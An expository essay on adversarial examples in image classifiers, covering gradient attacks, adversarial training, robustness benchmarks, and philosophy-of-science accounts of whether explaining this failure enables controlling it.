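# Adversarial examples: a decade of explanations and the missing robust model

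## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take in a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The change to the picture is usually too faint to notice. Attackers can fool speech recognisers and text classifiers in much the same way, and as early as 2004 spammers were getting past learned spam filters by padding their messages with innocent words. Image classification is still the standard test case, and human vision is an obvious benchmark for it.

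Deep-learning researchers took up the problem after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, how easily they could fool the image networks of the day. They took photographs that a network labelled correctly and used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. In one set they chose "ostrich", and the network gave that label to every altered photograph, although each looks the same as the original.

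Random noise is much less effective than adversarial changes at causing errors. The network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. It got none of the adversarial versions right, although the changes to them were far smaller.

The altered images also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues tested images built against one network on others, some with a different architecture and some trained on a separate half of the digit dataset. These networks often misclassified the images too, so the weakness could not be an accident of one training run or one sample of data. Transfer also means that an attacker who cannot inspect a network can build the attack using a substitute.

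Their first guess was that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of the space of possible images. Random sampling around a picture would almost never land in a pocket, even though there is one near practically every picture. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. There is a fraction as close as you like to any point on the number line, but a number picked at random is almost never a fraction. This would explain why ordinary testing misses the errors, but not why training should leave such pockets behind. The depth of the networks couldn't be the full explanation either, because the team had found the same weakness in softmax regression, a simple model with no hidden layers, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) recalled a year later in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

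### Classifiers, gradients and boundaries

A neural network classifier is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers. The output is a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted class.

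Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The standard method computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter rose a little. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. *A decade of adversarial examples* (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025) describes this method in detail. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient for the picture's 3,072 input values instead, and changes those values to raise the loss.

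Each picture can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another, and an adversarial example is a point just on the wrong side of it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty of preventing adversarial examples with a two-dimensional drawing of two groups of points. A small square around each point represents the changes an attacker may make. A straight line separates the two groups of points but cuts through some of the squares. A boundary that avoids all of the squares has to bend a good deal more.

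### Distances and budgets

Researchers measure how much an attacker has changed an image by its distance from the original. The ℓ∞ distance (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the greatest distance from the original that the attacker is allowed.

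On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is an ℓ∞ distance of ε = 8/255. The budget is written as a fraction because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale that range to run from 0 to 1. If a pixel has red at 120, green at 200 and blue at 64, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 192 to 208 and blue from 56 to 72. Each value can move about 3% of the full range in either direction, and the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once. With 17 choices for each value, the number of pictures within the budget has about 3,780 digits (somewhat fewer if some values lie near 0 or 255).

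An ℓ2 budget limits the overall size of a change, which can be concentrated in a few pixels or spread across many. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a sense of scale: a distance of 1.0 allows changing one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8. The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, as an ℓ∞ budget of that size allows, produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, so a model's score under one budget is weak evidence of its score under the other.

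The distance and the budget are part of a threat model, which also specifies what the attacker knows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, assumes a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the network. It takes its values of ε from earlier work, which set them so that no allowed change should alter the true label. But *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated, from a small human study of attacked CIFAR-10 images, that roughly one in ten no longer fits its original label. Many other changes, such as a rotation or a shift in colour, preserve a picture's meaning but fall far outside the budget. Croce and colleagues therefore describe robustness within these budgets as necessary but not sufficient.

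### The projected gradient attack

Nobody can check every picture within the budget, so attackers climb towards higher loss instead. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.) In the form that Mądry and colleagues use, each step computes

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )

where xᵗ is the picture after t steps, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, L the loss, ∇ₓ L the gradient with respect to the picture, and α the step size. Π stands for projection, which means moving a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, the attack goes like this:

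1. Start from a random picture within the budget. A red value of 120 might begin at 123.
2. Run the network on the picture, compute the loss for the correct label, and work backwards to the gradient for each of the 3,072 input values.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry. Where a higher value would raise the loss, add 2; where it would lower the loss, subtract 2. Suppose the red value goes up to 125.
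4. Project. After two more upward steps the red value would stand at 129, one more than the budget allows, so it goes back to 128. The same applies to anything below 0 or above 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then look at the label. If it is wrong, the picture is an adversarial example.

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because the ℓ∞ distance limits the change to each value separately. The fastest way to increase the loss, at least over a short distance, is therefore to change every value by the full step. The older "fast gradient sign" attack does this once, using the whole budget.

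PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss instead of the highest one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different images, but their final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, which would make PGD a good attack to train against.

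### Training against the attack

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked versions of its training images, generated afresh as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a single problem:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E(x,y)∼D [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ is the list of parameters, which is all that training can change.
- D is the distribution that the data come from, (x, y) is one picture with its correct label, and E is the average over such pairs.
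- δ is a perturbation, with one number for each input value, and S is the set of perturbations within the budget.
- L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss on the altered picture, still judged against the original label.
- ρ(θ) is therefore the average loss when every picture receives the worst perturbation allowed.

The maximization inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimization outside is training, which searches for parameters that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed perturbation. If ρ(θ) were practically zero, no perturbation in S would fool the model, whatever method the attacker used.

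In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of pictures and then makes an ordinary parameter update on the results. A classical theorem by Danskin justifies this shortcut by showing that the ordinary gradient, taken at the exact worst perturbation, also gives a direction that lowers ρ. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because the loss of these networks has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In the experiments, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily, but it did not reach zero, so the guarantee applies to an ideal solution and not to the trained networks. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

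### Reading the scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. The gap between the two is very large for an ordinary network. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports one with a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0% with a budget of 8/255.

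A network's measured robustness depends on the strongest attack tried. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but it scored 56.1% against the one-step sign attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty. Finding an adversarial example proves that a network is not robust on that picture, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is. An attack-based score is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and better attacks can only lower it. Computing true robustness exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in effect rules it out for large ones.

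Certified accuracy approaches the true figure from below. It is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which there is also a proof that no change within the budget alters the answer. The method of Cohen and colleagues, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and returns the most common label. If the top label has probability p and the runner-up q, that answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

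R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q) )

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, a guarantee out to 0.5 requires the same label on about 97.7% of noisy copies, if the runner-up takes all the rest. (Since p and q come from sampling, the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty.) On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at that distance with a model whose clean accuracy was 67%. A budget of 0.5 is tiny at this size. Spread evenly over the 150,528 input values, it comes to a third of one brightness step each.

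Certificates often greatly understate robustness, so most comparisons rely on attacks, which give reliable results only if they are strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that plain PGD can fail for numerical reasons. One CIFAR-10 network produced such extreme scores that the computed gradient was zero in almost every entry, so PGD had no useful direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any predicted label, and PGD then gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

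Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a set of four attacks that the user doesn't have to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls; one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 changes per picture without using gradients, so it still works where gradients are useless. Each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. When Croce and Hein re-tested over 50 published models, nearly all scored lower than their creators had reported. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest attack possible.

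RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves, with fixed budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. They exclude models with zero gradients, randomness in their outputs, or an optimisation loop that runs at every prediction, because these designs tend to defeat the standard attacks without making the model much more robust. Outsiders may submit attacks tailored to a particular model, and RobustBench then lists the model's lowest score under any attack. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but it includes no ordinary models for comparison, so the leaderboard alone does not show how much clean accuracy is lost in making a model robust.

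A good robustness score also doesn't mean that a model sees as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust classifiers matched a given participant's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time. People remain the natural standard because, as Trusov and colleagues argue, adversarial perturbations don't affect human perception, which shows that the task can be done.

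Researchers have offered many explanations of why networks misclassify adversarial examples, including the networks' near-linear response to small input changes and the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Yet after more than a decade of work, no classifier is as robust as a person, even on images 32 pixels wide.

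## What explaining a failure and controlling it each require

Whether the lack of a robust classifier counts against the explanations depends on what an explanation has to provide. James Woodward's interventionist account is the most useful here of the several answers philosophers of science have given. In his view, explaining an outcome means saying what it depends on and how it would change if someone altered those conditions.

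### Saying what would change

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, takes as his example the electric field around a long, straight wire with an even charge along its length. Physicists derive the strength of the field, E, from Coulomb's law, the basic law of the force between charges:

E = (1 / 2πε₀) · (λ / r)

Here λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire, and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and doubling the distance halves it. Coulomb's law also gives the field that would result if someone bent the wire into a circle or replaced it with a charged sphere. Replacing a copper wire with an iron one would make no difference. Woodward calls these answers to "what if things had been different" questions, and holds that an account explains an outcome if, and only if, it answers a range of such questions.

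How the conditions change matters. A barometer falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down doesn't bring on a storm. Woodward therefore asks what would happen under an intervention. An intervention on X must be the only reason that X changes, must affect the outcome only through X, and must not be correlated with any other cause of the outcome. Suppose a team trains a network on more pictures and also makes it larger. If the new network is more robust, the team cannot say which change helped.

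Most relationships of this kind hold only within limits. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out that this stops being true if it is stretched too far. The rule still explains how the spring behaves within its range. The relationship also doesn't have to be a law of nature. A rough formula for a plant's height in terms of water and fertiliser can explain the height, provided it correctly predicts what more water or fertiliser would do. This helps the study of neural networks, where there are many regularities but few candidates for laws.

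### Deducing the outcome from a law

An older account, set out by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948, treats an explanation as a deduction. The premises must be true and include at least one law of nature, and the outcome must follow from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* describes two well-known objections. The first is that we can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but we can also deduce the height from the shadow, which doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The second is that we can deduce that a man who regularly takes birth control pills won't get pregnant, since no man who takes them does, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Woodward's account correctly rules out both as explanations, because shortening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole's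 height, and the man wouldn't get pregnant without the pills either.

A network's formula, its parameters and the pixel values of an altered photograph together entail the label "ostrich". This deduction is valid, but it doesn't explain why networks are so easy to fool. Millière and Buckner (2024) make a similar point in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, arguing that a complete mathematical description of a language model would not, by itself, explain its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) add in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers already have this kind of exact description and can alter any part of a network. It is still not obvious how to use this to predict and control what a network does.

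A single adversarial example shows that slightly different pixels would have changed the label to "ostrich", but it doesn't explain much. White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, discuss a similar case in which a bank's model refuses a loan to a man who earns $32,000 but would have approved it at $35,000. This leaves open whether the model ignores every smaller rise, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. White and Garcez argue that a satisfactory explanation needs an equation, at least approximately true, that relates the inputs to the prediction. By that standard, finding thousands of adversarial examples doesn't by itself explain any of them.

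### Showing that something is impossible

Some explanations show why something is impossible. Nobody can share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children, whatever method they use, because 23 is not divisible by three.

Physics has explanations that resemble this one. Lange (2011), in *Conservation Laws in Scientific Explanations*, compares two derivations of Archimedes' principle, which states that the upward force on a submerged body equals the weight of the fluid it displaces. One derivation works from causes. Pressure increases with depth, so the fluid pushes harder on the bottom of the body than on the top, and the difference comes to exactly that weight. The other uses only the conservation of energy. Suppose a force F is just enough to raise the body slowly by a distance d. Fluid of the same volume sinks by d to fill the space, and the work done must equal the net gain in gravitational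 energy:

F·d = m_b·g·d − m_f·g·d, and therefore F = m_b·g − m_f·g

where m_b is the mass of the body, m_f the mass of the displaced fluid and g the strength of gravity. Without the fluid, lifting the body would take the full m_b·g, so the fluid must be supplying the missing m_f·g. Nothing in this derivation reveals how the fluid pushes. It is still an explanation, in Lange's view, if energy conservation limits what forces there could be, and is not just something that the actual forces happen to have in common. Lange (2023), in *Explanations by Constraint*, calls a principle of this sort a constraint. It would still have held if nature had contained other kinds of force.

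Understanding a failure doesn't always make it possible to prevent it. People thoroughly understand why perpetual motion machines fail, but they are no nearer to building one. Such a machine would do work forever without a supply of energy. One design from twelfth-century India is a wheel with weights that swing farther out on one side than on the other. The outer weights have more leverage, but at any moment there are fewer of them, so the two sides balance. An engineer who knows this can predict that the wheel will still stop with heavier weights, longer arms or tubes of mercury. Physicists can even be certain that a machine will fail before they know how. In 1900 Gabriel Lippmann described a ratchet that seemed to extract work from the random motion of molecules, but no one adequately explained why it couldn't until Marian Smoluchowski did in 1912.

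Woodward's account allows for explanation without control. An explanation tells us how to change an outcome "if only we were able to" alter the right conditions, and the alteration need not be physically possible. (In later work he classes explanations that cite something nobody could alter, such as the number of dimensions of space, as non-causal.) If an explanation traces the vulnerability to a cause that people can change, a failed remedy counts against it, because changing that cause should have helped. But if the explanation is that robust classifiers are impossible, failed attempts to build one are what it predicts. Human vision shows that robust classification is possible, so any impossibility would have to concern a particular kind of model or training.

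The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has applied the comparison with perpetual motion to AI as a whole. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists the premises of his argument. He argues that guaranteeing the safety of a superintelligent system for ever would be like writing the most complex software in history without a bug and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more, which nobody has done with any complex program. The analogy is weak because the laws of thermodynamics rule out every possible design for a perpetual motion machine, whereas the lack of bug-free software is only a record of past failures. His closest premise to a general principle is that a system able to modify itself can keep parts of its code outside itself, where no guarantee can cover them. That premise does not apply to an ordinary image classifier, whose parameters stay fixed after training.

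### Four kinds of control

"Control" is at least as ambiguous as "explanation". *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines it as one system's ability to influence another so as to bring about the states it wants. The survey then lists four types of control, taken from Yampolskiy, in which an AI system follows a person's wishes literally, applies common sense to them, infers the intention behind them, or decides for itself what is best for the person. A classifier doesn't interpret anyone's wishes, so for a failure such as misclassification, it is more useful to distinguish whether people can produce the failure at will, reduce it while making something else worse, remove it, or prove it absent.

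A smoke alarm that sounds when there is no fire shows that each of these is possible without the other three.

- **Producing it:** A tenant discovers that burning toast under the alarm sets it off every time. The tenant can't open the case or replace the alarm, and so can do nothing to improve it.
- **Reducing it:** Another alarm goes off at odd hours and nobody knows why. Its owner turns the sensitivity down and gets half as many false alarms, but a real fire now has to produce more smoke before anyone hears a warning.
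- **Removing it:** A third owner has an alarm with no sensitivity setting and replaces it with a different model, which detects fires just as well and never sounds without one. The owner doesn't know what used to set off the old alarm and has no proof that the new one is immune.
- **Proving it absent:** An inspector works only from circuit diagrams and can show that a particular design never sounds below a stated density of smoke. When a design fails the check, the inspector has no idea how to improve it.

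Researchers have been able to produce adversarial examples for image classifiers at will since 2013, but nobody has eliminated the vulnerability. Adversarial training reduces it, though it also lowers accuracy on clean images and requires more computation. Certificates prove that the failure cannot occur, but only for particular images and small perturbations.

People can often control an outcome they barely understand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a randomised trial can establish that a drug works without showing how. Doctors then know what to change and what will follow, which is a small part of what Woodward requires of an explanation. Going from explanation to control is harder. Low air pressure helps explain the storm, but nobody can raise the pressure. Where people can change the cause, doing so may spoil something else they need, or the cause may stop having the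 same effect before the change is large enough, as with the spring.

A guarantee is harder still, because the relationship must then hold in every case. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging theory that favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over strict bounds on the worst case. Robust accuracy depends on the worst allowed change to each image, but a theory could predict it to the nearest percentage point for a whole class of networks without proving that any particular image will be classified correctly under every allowed change.

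### The argument from adversarial examples

Simon and colleagues expect a mature theory to be useful for safety. By identifying the variables and mechanisms that matter in large models, it could help provide the clarity needed for "reliability, oversight, and control". The history of adversarial examples suggests an argument against that hope:

1. Researchers have substantially explained why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples.
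2. Robust models have not followed.
3. If understanding gave control, they would have.
4. What holds for adversarial examples holds for neural networks in general.

Conclusion: nobody should expect a theory of neural networks to make them controllable.

The first three premises imply that understanding this one failure has not enabled researchers to control it, and the fourth extends that conclusion to other failures. "Control" here has to mean removing the failure, or at least reducing it to a stated level with acceptable trade-offs. Being able to produce the failure doesn't count, since researchers already do that easily. Control need not include a proof of robustness, since people have no such proof for their own eyesight either.

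Premises 1 and 2 can both be true only if an explanation can be good without having led to a robust model. Woodward's standard allows this, because a correct explanation may cite a cause that nobody can change. But one can also accept premise 2 and reject premise 1, as Salvatore and colleagues do when they describe the geometric reasons for the persistence of adversarial examples as still "mysterious". On that view, we lack robust models because we don't yet understand why adversarial examples persist.

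In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy reported a similar pattern for AI safety as a whole, with apparently no direct progress on the problem of control but a significantly deeper understanding of how difficult it is. To see what to change, however, researchers need to know what causes a problem, not just that it is hard.

Millière and Buckner provide some support for premise 3. They argue that explaining something by its mechanisms reveals opportunities to manipulate and control it that a description or a law does not. People may still be unable to use those opportunities, for any of the reasons that keep them from stopping storms, or may take a long time to do so. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines came before thermodynamics. Theory and technology therefore need not advance together, and a decade may be too short to test the premise. Premise 3 fails outright if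 what researchers have come to understand is that models of the present kind cannot be robust.

Salvatore and colleagues give the best support for premise 4. They call their work a "cautionary tale" for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A classifier has to behave well over an exponentially large space of possible images, and a general AI system has to do so over an exponentially large space of images and text, which may be harder still. The comparison is fair for goals that allow no exceptions, but it is much less convincing for goals such as cheaper training or better average performance, where a few bad inputs do little harm.

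### Questions for each explanation

Much therefore depends on the details of each explanation. Four questions bring them out:

1. What does the failure depend on, according to the explanation? The answer should name something that could have been different and say how the number or size of errors would then change. "Networks are complicated" does neither.
2. What tests has the explanation passed? An experiment that changes the proposed cause and holds everything else fixed is better evidence than a correlation across existing networks, which may be no more informative than the barometer.
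3. What remedy does it imply? There may be none, if the cause is beyond anyone's reach or if the explanation shows that robustness is impossible for a certain kind of model.
4. What did the remedy achieve? The answer has to include robust accuracy under strong attacks and any loss of clean accuracy. A remedy can fail even though the explanation is right, for instance because it changed the cause too little.

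## Linearity and tilted decision boundaries

According to the earliest detailed explanation, neural networks are easy to fool because they respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, when the usual guess was that extreme non-linearity was the cause. Their argument takes a few lines of arithmetic, and it led directly to a fast attack that made adversarial training practical.

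### Small changes that add up

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If x is the list of input values, w the list of weights and η the perturbation, the score for the altered picture is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker shifts the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative, so that every change moves the score in the same direction. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the changes cancel out. A sum of n random steps typically ends about √n steps from its start, so the score moves by only about εm√n.

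For a CIFAR-10 picture, n is 3,072 and ε is usually 8/255, or 0.0314. Taking m = 0.1 as an illustration:

- **Aligned signs:** εmn = 0.0314 × 0.1 × 3,072 ≈ 9.6
- **Random signs:** εm√n = 0.0314 × 0.1 × 55.4 ≈ 0.17

In logistic regression, a standard linear classifier for two classes, the score is the logarithm of the odds. An attack that shifts the score by 9.6 multiplies the odds by about 15,000, while random noise that shifts it by 0.17 multiplies them by about 1.2, even though both change each pixel value by the same amount. This would explain why random noise is so much weaker than an attack.

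Neural networks are not linear as a whole, but their parts nearly are. The most common unit, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Engineers like such units because they make networks easier to train. If the whole network is close to linear near a picture x, then so is its loss:

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η·∇ₓL

The gradient ∇ₓL now plays the part of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the best perturbation as

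η = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs only one gradient, whereas Szegedy and colleagues used a slow numerical search. It finds the exact worst perturbation for logistic regression, but for a neural network the result depends on how accurate the linear approximation is.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They allowed a change of 0.25 per pixel, which is large but leaves the digits legible. A network with nearly linear "maxout" units misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They also moved a digit steadily along the attack direction and plotted the score for each class. The plots were nearly straight, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of distances, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier idea of tiny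 pockets.

The linear account could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If different networks all resemble the same linear classifier, an attack on one should push the others towards the same wrong label. To test this, the team took adversarial digits that the maxout network had misclassified and ran them through a softmax regression, a purely linear model. When the softmax regression was also wrong, it gave the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing among the nine wrong digits.

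### Less linear units, and training on the attack

If linearity is the cause, less linear networks should do better. Goodfellow and colleagues tried radial basis function (RBF) units, which respond strongly only to inputs near a stored centre. A shallow RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits, so a user could have told that something was wrong. However, RBF units generalise poorly, because ordinary variation in handwriting can move a digit away from the centre. Deeper networks with enough of this kind of non-linearity to resist attack had high error even on their training data. The team suspected a general trade-off between making a model easy to train and making it hard to fool.

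Their other remedy was to train the network on both clean digits and digits altered by FGSM, weighting the two losses equally. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the clean error rate fell slightly too. As a control, they trained a network on digits with each pixel randomly moved up or down by ε. It still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, as expected from the arithmetic, since random changes hardly move the score and so teach the network little.

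These are good results for a theory that takes half a page to explain. But the 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack the team had used in training, which turned out to matter a lot.

### Is linearity to blame?

Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the original score w·x grows with the number of inputs, as the shift εmn does, provided that the weights and pixel values keep the same general distribution. Larger pictures therefore don't increase the shift relative to the score.

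They checked this with a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary and as wide a gap as possible. They trained it to tell 3s from 7s, first at the usual 28 × 28 pixels and then at 200 × 200. Fooling the classifier on 99% of digits required an ℓ2 distance of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread evenly, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger images have fifty times as many pixels. This objection refutes the claim that high dimension by itself makes a classifier easy to fool, but an attack still has a √n advantage over random noise, because that advantage doesn't depend on the original score.

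Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Their pictures had random noise in the left half, while the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learned to ignore the noise and weight all the pixels on the right equally. An attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey to reach its boundary, and a person would then be unsure of the class too.

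Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021) argue in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* that these two experiments refute both predictions of the linear theory, that every linear classifier is vulnerable and that vulnerability increases with dimension. This is slightly unfair on the first prediction, because the original derivation shows only that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples. But Goodfellow and colleagues also concluded that linear models "lack the capacity to resist adversarial perturbation", and the half-noise pictures are a counterexample to that.

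Another problem for the theory is that real networks with ReLU units are only piecewise linear. Their input space divides into regions, and the network is exactly linear within each. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, devised a way to find every region that a straight line passes through. The line from a picture to its FGSM version crossed many regions, whereas it would stay within one if the linear account were literally true. It usually crossed more regions than a line of the same length in a random direction (36% more at the median, in one set of ordinary networks). Along the way, the gradient differed from the gradient at the original picture by more than 250% on average.

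Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the theory's basic assumption is false. It is false as an exact statement, but FGSM can work without it. The attack succeeds whenever the signs of the original gradient still indicate fairly well which changes increase the loss, even if the loss doesn't rise linearly. Their other finding is harder to reconcile with the theory. Networks trained for robustness crossed up to five times fewer linear regions than ordinary ones for the same change in input, so on the linear account they should have been easier to fool.

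Whether an attack succeeds depends on the slope of the network's response relative to the gap between class scores, or in other words on how far the picture is from the decision boundary. Linearity doesn't determine this, since a linear function can be almost flat, and neither does steepness alone. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained MNIST networks that differed only in the strength of the penalty on large weights. The penalty clearly affected how confident the networks were on attacked digits, but it had no consistent effect on how many they got right, and the accuracy curves for the different penalties kept crossing. A likely reason is that smaller weights shrink the gaps between class scores along with the effect of the attack.

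### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin offer an explanation of why the boundary is so close to pictures that the network classifies correctly. Pictures vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Overall brightness varies a lot, for example, while many fine patterns of pixel-level noise hardly vary. A boundary can tilt along a direction of low variance without changing many labels, because few pictures lie far enough along that direction to end up on the other side, but the tilt brings the boundary closer to all of the pictures.

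For data with a bell-shaped distribution they worked out the cost exactly. Let v be the variance along the direction that separates the classes, and v_z the variance along the direction of tilt. Tilting the boundary from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂ changes this share of the labels:

(1/π) · [ arctan( √(v_z/v) · tan θ₂ ) − arctan( √(v_z/v) · tan θ₁ ) ]

With v = 1 and v_z = 0.000001, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of labels. A typical picture's distance from the boundary shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle, from 0.99 to 0.16 of its value at zero tilt. So test accuracy hardly changes, but an attacker needs a perturbation only a sixth as large.

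Overfitting might tilt a boundary in this way, by fitting accidents of the training data that don't carry over to new data. To test this, Tanay and Griffin went back to their half-noise pictures and replaced 5% of them with pure noise, which no rule can label better than chance. When an SVM was allowed some training errors, its boundary stayed within 3° of the ideal. An SVM that had to classify every training picture correctly used a direction of low variance that happened to separate the noise, and its boundary tilted by 87°. Faint, speckled perturbations much like the ones that fool deep networks then fooled this second SVM.

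This is an intervention that meets Woodward's requirements. Both classifiers were linear and were trained on the same pictures. Only the tolerance for training errors changed, and strong adversarial examples appeared. This shows that tilting is enough to cause the problem in a linear model, but Tanay and Griffin only hypothesize that it is the cause in deep networks.

It suggests regularisation as the remedy, which penalises complicated or extreme solutions during training. For the 3s and 7s, the simplest boundary lies midway between the average 3 and the average 7. Weak regularisation gave a boundary tilted from this one by 92% of a right angle. Strengthening the regularisation reduced the tilt and at first improved test accuracy, but beyond a certain point accuracy began to fall.

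This worked only when the SVM operated directly on pixel values. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the pixels to have equal variance, a common preparatory step, even the best-tuned regularisation left a tilt of 95% of a right angle. The rescaling had magnified the directions of low variance, so using them no longer required large weights. A deep network transforms its input many times, and they admitted that they did not know how to regularise one effectively. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training provides effective regularisation by removing the tilt along directions of low variance.

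### Attacks that leave the data manifold

Many researchers think that realistic images lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Directions that lead off the surface are the extreme case of low variance, since the data don't vary along them at all. Ordinary training doesn't control what a network does off the surface.

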